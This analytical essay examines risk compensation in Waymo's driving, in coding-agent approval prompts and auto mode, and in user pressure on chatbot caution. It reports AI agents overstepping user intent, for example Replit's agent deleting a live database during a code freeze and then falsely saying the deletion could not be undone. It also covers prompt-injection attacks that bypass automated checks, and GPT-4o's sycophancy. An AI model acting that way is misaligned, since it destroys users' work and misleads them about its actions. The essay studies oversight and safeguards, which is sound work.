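The injury rate fell by about 17% overall, and in all four areas with data for both periods. The overall fall could easily be chance, since there were fewer than 100 crashes in each period. The fall was larger in San Francisco, where residents noticed the new driving style most. A fall that large would happen by chance only about one time in 25, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests because San Francisco was singled out as the most striking of the four areas.

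Waymo's overall crash rate understates the improvement within cities because its driving shifted toward places with higher crash rates. Phoenix has a low rate, and its share of Waymo's miles fell from 44% to 25%, while the share in Los Angeles, where the rate is higher, rose from 20% to 29%. With the old mix of cities, the recent overall rate would have been about 0.58 instead of 0.62.

Within the Bay Area, the bias probably runs the other way. Waymo adjusts its estimate for human drivers to match the neighborhoods where its cars operate. That estimate fell from 7.91 injury crashes per million miles in the September release to 6.71 in the June one, probably because the cars have moved into places where everyone crashes less. Subtracting the releases again gives a human rate of about 5.6 for the newer miles, 29% lower than before, so easier streets may account for more than half of the 45%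 fall in Waymo's own rate. This estimate is rough because the human figures for other cities rise and fall between releases in ways that suggest Waymo has revised its calculations.

A June 2025 change in reporting rules is unlikely to matter. The government stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, but companies must still report all crashes that injure someone, according to Waymo's release notes (2025).

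The most serious crashes show no sign of an increase either. The published figures imply three crashes with serious or fatal injuries through September 2025, and the total was still three in June 2026, after another 144 million miles. The total excludes crashes for which Waymo hadn't yet obtained the police report, so a few may be added later.

More assertive cars should also have more collisions at intersections and with pedestrians, because they take smaller gaps, and be hit from behind less often, because they hesitate less. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections fell from eight in the earlier period to seven in the later one, and those with pedestrians fell from four to three, although the cars drove 13% more miles. Front-to-rear crashes, in which the Waymo may be either the front or the rear car, stayed at 44. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and are the kind where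 its advantage over human drivers is smallest.

Head-on crashes may be an exception. Three were severe enough to set off an airbag through September 2025, and six were in the next nine months. Waymos crossing double yellow lines more often could cause such an increase, but so could other drivers straying into a Waymo's lane, and there are far too few crashes to tell.

These figures make it unlikely that assertiveness has greatly increased injuries on city streets, but they don't rule out a smaller increase. Waymo was also improving its software in other ways, and the injury rate might have fallen further if the cars had stayed polite. Suppose those other improvements alone would have cut the rate from 0.74 to 0.50. The actual rate of 0.62 would then mean that assertiveness had canceled half of the gain, so f, Evans's measure of the behavioral response, would be −0.5. If the other improvements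 would only have cut the rate to 0.62, f would be zero. Waymo could estimate f more precisely by running the polite and assertive settings on similar cars in the same neighborhoods, but it publishes no results by software version, because dividing the miles into smaller groups makes the estimates less certain.

The September 2025 dividing line is also imprecise. Waymo updates its software regularly, and people were already noticing bolder driving that month, so the earlier period includes some assertive driving. That overlap would tend to hide a change in either direction.

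Waymo's cars had nearly as many injury crashes in those nine months as in all the years before, but only because they drove so much more. At current rates, the total number of injury crashes would rise only if Waymo's cars drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

### The freeway ban

These comparisons with human drivers cover only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, and freeway driving has recently caused it the most trouble with regulators.

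On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). At about the same time, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

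The DMV acted partly because earlier fixes hadn't worked. *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (KQED, 2026) reports that Waymos had also driven into construction zones in May, which led to restrictions and corrective measures. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the problem. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that after the November ban, the company stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order didn't apply. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

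It isn't clear that assertive settings caused either incident. They could explain the attempt to overtake a line of police cars, but the software may not have recognized what the police were doing. Entering a closed lane looks more like a failure to recognize the closure, and a more cautious car with the same flaw might also have entered it, at a lower speed.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing. An injury-crash rate would therefore leave out that incident, as well as the school bus violations in which nobody was hurt. Construction workers on a freeway have little protection, and waiting for enough injuries to make the statistics reliable would be a poor way to find out how dangerous the cars are around them. Regulators could instead track how often cars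 enter a closed lane per thousand closures they encounter. That rate would show whether the fixes after May reduced the problem, or whether the cars were just driving past more construction sites by November.

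## Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents have recently moved from an arrangement like Tesla's, where users choose the settings, toward one like Waymo's, where the company chooses them. At first, users decided how closely to check an agent's actions. In August 2026, after finding that many users had already stopped checking, Anthropic changed the default on most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code.

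A coding agent is an AI model that carries out software tasks a user describes. It reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or needs an answer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which command to run.

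Most of the danger comes from the commands an agent runs. Users can find a bad edit when they review the code, but a command can delete a database or send a password to a stranger without leaving a trace in the finished program. Permission prompts give the user a chance to stop such commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might try something dangerous. The agent may go further than the user wanted, misjudge how much a command will affect, follow hostile instructions hidden in something it reads (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository.

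Each prompt takes only a few seconds to answer, but the user has to stay at the keyboard to answer it. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described giving Claude Code a difficult installation job with prompts turned off. The job took 40 minutes and three more instructions, and he had breakfast in the meantime. He said using the agent this way felt like "a completely different product". Prompts meet Hedlund's conditions for compensation about as fully as anything in a car does, because people can't miss them, have a strong motive to get rid of them, and can do so with one setting.

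### How users loosened the safeguard

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written their own rules allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

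The 97% figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them. Automated reviewers approve a similar share. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves around 99% of requests. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewer in the code editor Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it checks.

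Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond when Claude Code presents a plan for approval. They reject 39% of plans, which shows that they don't approve everything out of habit. But a user can reject a safe plan because they want the program built differently, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of care.

The rules and settings are better evidence because they apply to commands nobody has seen yet. Someone who allows every Python program has approved the dangerous ones in advance. OpenAI noticed that a "sizable minority" of users among its own staff allowed every command that began with "python". Trębacz and colleagues add that some people respond to frequent prompts by giving Codex full access to the computer, and others approve commands they don't understand.

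Some prompts give even an attentive user little information about what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to auto-approve. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often auto-approve leads to harm.

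### Why people stop checking

Users also loosen their supervision as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that new users let Claude Code auto-approve every action in about 20% of their sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does after one instruction. According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the study, new users had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had at least 750.

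Anthropic thought the gradual rise suggested "a steady accumulation of trust". But it also pointed out that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some people may have been setting the product up the way they had always wanted it (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026). Selection may also matter, because people who use a coding agent 750 times are probably keener on it than those who give up after 20.

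Some of the loosening is risk compensation in the strict sense. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55% when safeguards limited risky actions. Taking less care in an isolated environment may do little harm, since a command that can only damage a disposable copy of the project hardly needs careful review.

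Fatigue is also part of the explanation. A third of the same respondents said they had become less careful about prompts over time, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These people have grown used to the prompts or tired of them, as people do with other repeated warnings, even though their environment is no safer.

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns is weak evidence that experienced users supervise agents better. It is plausible that they stopped approving routine steps so that they could watch the whole job and step in when it matters. But interruptions would rise even if supervision hadn't improved, because users who turn prompts off can no longer reject a bad command at the prompt and have to interrupt to stop it. Experienced users' turns may also be longer. If they contain twice as many actions, interrupting 9% of them means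 slightly fewer interruptions per action than interrupting 5% of the shorter turns.

People also tend to interrupt agents for reasons other than danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. About 65% said they stepped in when the agent had misunderstood the task, and 54% when it chose a poor approach. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. Interrupting is a good way to redirect work that is going wrong, but a deletion may finish before anyone can react.

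Wu and colleagues found no sign that programmers who gave agents more freedom took more care elsewhere, as would be expected if experienced users were directing their supervision better. Programmers who granted more autonomy approved actions without close review more often in 48 of 77 comparisons, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Programmers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly more careful with commands. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

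Of the people who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more commands, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported, and the survey can't show what caused the gap.

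### What people catch

Anthropic also tested how many dangerous commands people stop. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

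The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, its replacement for prompts. In auto mode, a second AI model checks each potentially risky action against the user's instructions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or out of bounds. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, less than 1 percentage point more than auto mode alone.

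Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who rushed. Even 17% is very low, so fatigue within a session can't be the main problem.

This decline means that asking for approval more often can make people less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose one system asks about every command, and a dangerous one comes after 50 harmless ones, when the user has a 5% chance of stopping it. Another system asks only when a command looks risky. It fails to flag 40% of dangerous commands, but the user is less fatigued and stops 17% of the rest, which is about 10% of all dangerous commands and twice the first system's rate.

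The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. Someone whose company's database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also makes the product that won. However, a smaller experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, had a similar result. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a human explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

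People describe themselves as much more careful. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully. The respondents weren't the testers in Anthropic's experiment, but it's hard to see how nearly half of users could read carefully if only about one tester in six stopped a clearly dangerous command, even early in a session.

From these results, we can roughly estimate f, Evans's measure of the behavioral response, for the prompts themselves. If a fully attentive person would stop 90% of dangerous commands and real users stop 13.6%, f is about −0.85. Little of this shortfall is risk compensation, since the testers hadn't gained any new protection that would explain their carelessness.

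### Serious harm in real sessions

Data from real Claude Code sessions are consistent with the laboratory result. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how explicitly the user had asked for the action and on how much harm it did, from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

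This comparison covers only sessions that the safety systems flagged, and Anthropic's post doesn't include the flagging rates. Auto mode sessions can run longer and do more, so the systems might flag them more often. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. At 6.3% and 2.4%, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode loses its advantage per session if the systems flag its sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

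Users also chose the mode themselves. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, and users who follow this advice make manual sessions look more dangerous by doing riskier work in them. Longer auto mode sessions create a bias in the other direction. If an auto mode session gets twice as much done, an equal rate of harm per session would mean half as much harm per task. The production data are consistent with the experiment, but they can't show whether there is a benefit or how large it is.

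### How much extra risk would cancel the gain

The experiment gives a better estimate of the engineering effect. The automated check cut the share of dangerous commands that got through from 86.4% to 11%. Agents would therefore have to attempt about 7.8 times as many dangerous commands (86.4 ÷ 11) for as many to get through as before. If they attempted twice as many, f would be only about −0.15.

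The break-even point depends on how well the user was checking before.

| Supervision before the switch | Dangerous commands missed before | Missed with the automated check | Rise in attempts that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts off | 100% | 11% | 9.1 times |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 11% | 8.6 times |
| Average tester | 86.4% | 11% | 7.8 times |
| Reviewer who stops half | 50% | 11% | 4.5 times |
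| Reviewer who stops 95% | 5% | 11% | None, because misses more than double |

Some evidence suggests that people do more with agents when they don't have to approve each step. Among companies and teams that adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests (finished changes ready for a colleague to review). If dangerous commands rose in proportion, f would be about −0.04. Keen users may also have adopted auto mode first, in which case it caused even less of the extra output.

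Runs have also become longer, but mostly the longest ones. *Measuring agent autonomy* reports that between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic didn't introduce auto mode until March 2026, so it can't have caused this increase. The work has become more consequential too. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent deploying, configuring or otherwise operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%.

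A deliberately harsh calculation combines these changes and attributes them all to auto mode, although rising capability probably explains much of the change. It assumes that auto mode made runs 1.8 times as long, raised output by another 25%, and made each mistake 1.5 times as harmful because more of the work involved live systems. Together, these effects would multiply harm by about 3.4. The value of f would then be about −0.35, meaning that nearly two-thirds of the gain would remain.

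This calculation measures harm per user. Total harm also depends on how many people use agents and how many they leave running. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode. With prompts on, someone would have to stay up to answer them, so this work and its risks might not exist. If auto mode led to eight times as much agent work of the same kind, total harm would be slightly higher than before.

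The 11% may be too optimistic for ordinary accidents. In its engineering post, Anthropic reports testing an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. At 17%, the break-even point for the average tester would fall to about 5.1, but that assumes people would still miss 86.4% of these subtler cases, and they might miss more.

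A careful reviewer could therefore be less safe with the automated check. Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. A reviewer who stops 89% of dangerous commands would be equally safe either way, and one who stops more loses safety by switching, even if the agent behaves the same.

By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic automatically moved users who had never chosen a default to auto mode, and this group could include careful people who were happy with prompts. Users who had set a different default kept it, though Anthropic asked some of them in a one-time message if they wanted to switch. Someone who had permanently turned prompts off has the most to gain from auto mode but could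 easily stay without it.

### Willison's objections

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that constant prompts don't keep people safe. He accepted that the automated check was better than asking people to approve everything, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, particularly on prompt injection, which worries him more than accidents.

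His concern exposes a limit of the 7.8 calculation, which assumes that the check misses about the same share of dangerous commands however many there are. This is reasonable for accidents, because an agent that makes a mistake isn't looking for gaps in the check. But an attacker can look for a kind of command that gets through and use it repeatedly, and the average miss rate is then a poor measure of the danger. Within three weeks of his first post, Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said got past the check 80% of the time.

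Anthropic's own figures on prompt injection were much better. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to attempt 720 attacks against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with approval prompts off and no automated check, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models themselves therefore provided almost all of the protection in this test, and too few attacks succeeded to show whether the check added anything.

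Willison would rather rely on a sandbox, an environment that limits which files an agent can touch and which websites it can reach. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), he explained that he trusts fixed limits more than another AI model's judgment, which can vary each time. A sandbox also makes risk compensation much less worrying, because even if a user turns off every prompt and leaves the agent unattended, any damage is limited to what the sandbox lets the agent reach.

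Useful work often needs access to something outside the sandbox. Anthropic says that users must configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that anything requiring the network breaks the isolation. Each exception removes some of the protection, and a user tired of configuring exceptions has the same motive to allow everything as a user tired of approval prompts.

### Other vendors

OpenAI combines the two approaches. Codex works inside a sandbox, and in auto-review mode a second agent decides whether Codex may act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from use by OpenAI's own staff, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials, so it interrupted the user only three times, instead of the 720 times manual approval would have required. *Running Codex safely* describes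 OpenAI's own setup, which also limits network access.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped the user's instructions. This is close to the 89% for Claude Code, but the companies used different tests, so it doesn't show that the products are equally safe. Calculating a break-even point like the 7.8 from OpenAI's figures would require a test of how many of the same cases people would stop.

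Cursor has made automated review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at all, whereas some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked within their organization. They present the low interruption rate as a success, and fewer interruptions are more convenient for users. But the rate would also be low if the automated reviewer missed most dangerous commands, and they don't report how many it catches.

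Users can't always tell when an AI is reviewing an agent's actions in their place. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including the ordinary Claude app. With the app set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking the user, apparently because an AI reviewer had approved it. A draft is harmless, but a user who believes they see every action may leave the agent with more access than they otherwise would.

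### The Replit deletion and cheap undo

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Evidently nothing in the software enforced this instruction, which was only text for the agent to follow. A permission prompt would at least have stopped the command until he answered.

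The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. This was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. Replit's documentation already said that users could roll a project and its database back to an earlier state, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. Lemkin later told Fortune that knowing more about AI wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but would have led him to challenge the agent's claim that it couldn't be undone.

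Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. Separate databases protect users who don't read prompts, because a command they carelessly approve during development can no longer affect live data. Better rollback helps users recover from mistakes, but it may also encourage more of them.

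*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes how developers could trade away the safety gained from an undo feature. An agent is often unsure what its user wants. It can ask, which annoys people and trains them to click yes, or it can guess. If users can easily undo a wrong guess, the developer has less reason to make the agent ask and may let it act on weaker evidence. The developer gets a smoother product, while someone else may suffer the harm from actions that can't be undone. Bhatia and Neuman call this both risk compensation and moral hazard. Both terms apply here because the undo feature does reduce the harm from a typical mistake.

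Suppose an agent makes 50 wrong guesses a month, and all of them cause lasting harm because users have no good way to undo them. A good undo feature lets users reverse 45, but the other five do permanent damage, for example by sending a confidential file to the wrong person. The developer then lets the agent guess more freely, and it makes 200 wrong guesses a month. If the proportions stay the same, users undo 180 and the other 20 cause lasting harm. That is still fewer than the original 50, so f is about −0.33 and most of the gain survives. But the number of irreversible mistakes has risen from five to 20. If these are the ones that matter most, users may be worse off than they were without the undo feature.

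Bhatia and Neuman say this is a hypothesis they haven't measured. But there are signs that people would make the trade. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade programmers to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. Anthropic lets auto mode edit files inside a project without a check, partly because users can review these edits through version control, which keeps a history of every saved change. This seems sensible as long as the developer limits the extra freedom to actions that users can reverse.

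Bhatia and Neuman propose counting every rollback against the agent that made it necessary, much as aviation safety programs record near misses. In the example, the rise from 45 rollbacks to 180 would show that the agent had become more careless, while a count of lasting harm alone would suggest only that the product had become safer. Replit could have looked for such a rise after improving its rollback system in 2025. But the other safeguards it introduced in response to the deletion would have complicated the comparison, and with better rollback, people would also roll back mistakes that they had previously fixed by hand.

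## User pressure on chatbot caution

Chatbot users can't turn off most of a model's caution the way a programmer can turn off tiresome approval prompts, because the developer built it in during training. But if enough users dislike a cautious behavior, the developer may train the next version differently.

Users push against two kinds of chatbot caution: refusing requests and telling people something unwelcome, such as that they owe a friend an apology. A chatbot that instead agrees with people or flatters them too much is sycophantic.

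### How reactions reach the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. If OpenAI gives more weight to what users like, safety counts for relatively less in the score.

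Users also influence a chatbot just before release. OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of them and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the current version. A less cautious model can do better in this comparison even if user ratings played no part in its training. After release, OpenAI can see how many users keep coming back, and strong enough public complaints can make it reverse a decision.

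### What a refusal costs

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons. Normal answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds, such as safety or legality, won 8% of the time overall and 4% against normal answers. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live prices, won 13% of the time against normal answers. Users therefore seem to dislike something about ethical refusals beyond not getting an answer.

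The votes also barely distinguished justified refusals from mistaken ones. Of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% as potentially unsafe. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Even on flagged prompts, refusals lost about four times as often as they won. A developer that trained a model on these votes alone would teach it to refuse less on both flagged and unflagged prompts.

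*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same indifference in an experiment with 480 people. Participants read requests, each paired with a motive. For example, a request for classic jokes might come from someone compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted to turn the jokes against certain groups. Participants preferred a full answer whatever the motive, but they were playing a role and might feel differently about a real person with bad intentions.

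Zheng and colleagues also tested partial compliance, where the chatbot gives general information but leaves out the details someone would need to act on it. This reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Partial compliance could therefore relieve some pressure on developers without giving away anything dangerous. However, the partial answers in the study were deliberately vague and included no notice that details had been left out, so users may not realize anything is missing.

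Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used existing chat logs to estimate whether refusals make people stop using a chatbot, which votes don't show. Because chatbot responses are partly random, the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made another message 3 to 17 percentage points less likely, and in the other six it had no clear effect.

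Simply comparing users who were refused with users who were answered can greatly overstate the effect of refusals, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner anyway. With the chatbot Koala-13b, people whose request the model refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue. When Kireyev accounted for what they had asked, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

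In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the non-blank messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the original request. Refusals also appeared to lead to more follow-up messages, though this effect could be due to chance. A company that tracks only engagement could mistake attempts to get around a safeguard for satisfaction.

Refusals probably have a small effect on total use of a general chatbot. About 2.7% of the responses in Pasch's data were ethical refusals. If each made the user 10 percentage points less likely to continue, the share of all conversations that continue would fall by about 0.3 points. The effect could be much larger for a role-play or companion app, where people make risky requests more often. Kireyev measured only whether people continued the same conversation, not whether they switched to another chatbot the next day.

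Some users probably switch chatbots when one refuses a request. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to model which chatbots people would choose. They found that strict moderation by the leading companies helps weaker open models compete for risky prompts. If a user gets the same dangerous answer elsewhere, the refusal has prevented less harm than the developer would estimate from its records.

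### The appeal of flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to either justify or criticize their behavior.

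In the live conversations, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. These percentages are differences in average ratings, so the 13% means a rise of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, not that 13% more people would return.

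The study may overstate how much a developer would lose by making its chatbot less flattering. The critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few people would enjoy. A chatbot that weighed both sides might be nearly as popular as the flattering one. Even so, flattery could affect total use more than refusals do, since it can influence every conversation about someone's personal life.

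### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI concluded that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

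OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version mostly looked good, and users in the comparison test liked it, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reaction, then began withdrawing it on April 28.

Users in the test were more likely to come back to the new version each day, according to four employees cited in a New York Times investigation, which The Star and Khaleej Times reprinted as *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025). The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the new version was too eager to keep conversations going, but the company overruled them.

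In this case, user pressure weakened a safeguard because OpenAI relied on ratings that made a worse model look better. This wasn't risk compensation, since OpenAI hadn't added a new protection that made it comfortable with more flattery. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how much sycophancy rose, so we can't calculate f.

Withdrawing the update removed only the flattery that the update had added. In March, before the update, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The flattering responses in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, five months before the update.

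OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over sycophancy or similar problems, even if users liked the new model. That would limit the influence of user ratings on launch decisions, where OpenAI had given them more weight than its testers' concerns.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts without notice. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some people were canceling their subscriptions.

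Altman gave way to complaints within days, promising to restore GPT-4o for paying users and to "watch usage" to decide how long to keep it (Willison, 2025). By August 12, it was back in the menu by default for all paying users. OpenAI later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move creative work to a new model, so not everyone who complained wanted to be flattered.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, despite new protests. Some business customers kept limited access until April. By the February retirement, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. This probably understates how many people wanted to use it, because free users couldn't choose it and many paying users stay with the default.

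It may also understate their share of the harm. If the people who kept using GPT-4o were 20 times as likely as others to become unhealthily dependent on a chatbot, they would make up about 2% of all cases. So if GPT-5 was safer, restoring the old model gave up little of the overall safety gain, though the people who went back to it got none of that gain.

### Altman's case for relaxing restrictions

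OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious in the months after the April update, which seems to have made it less popular. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the New York Times investigation, reports that he also cited intense competition. One goal was a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

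That same month, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for people's mental health. He said the company could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. He also promised a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o and, from December, erotica for age-verified adults. After the erotica plan drew criticism, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

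This is an open statement of the reasoning behind risk compensation. A company with better mental-health safeguards can allow more, which can be a reasonable trade. If the new tools prevent 60% of the harm that conversations would otherwise cause, risky conversations could become up to 2.5 times as common without total harm exceeding its earlier level.

But this works only if the new tools protect against the risks that the relaxation adds. Software that detects suicidal messages may not help someone who slowly becomes attached to an erotic chatbot and never mentions a crisis. OpenAI later said it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the feature, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). This suggests the mitigation Altman described hadn't resolved those concerns.

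The safeguards may also not have been the real reason OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's restrictions. Turley's memo suggests that the company had strong commercial reasons to do so anyway. Better safeguards may have removed an obstacle or just made the decision easier to defend.

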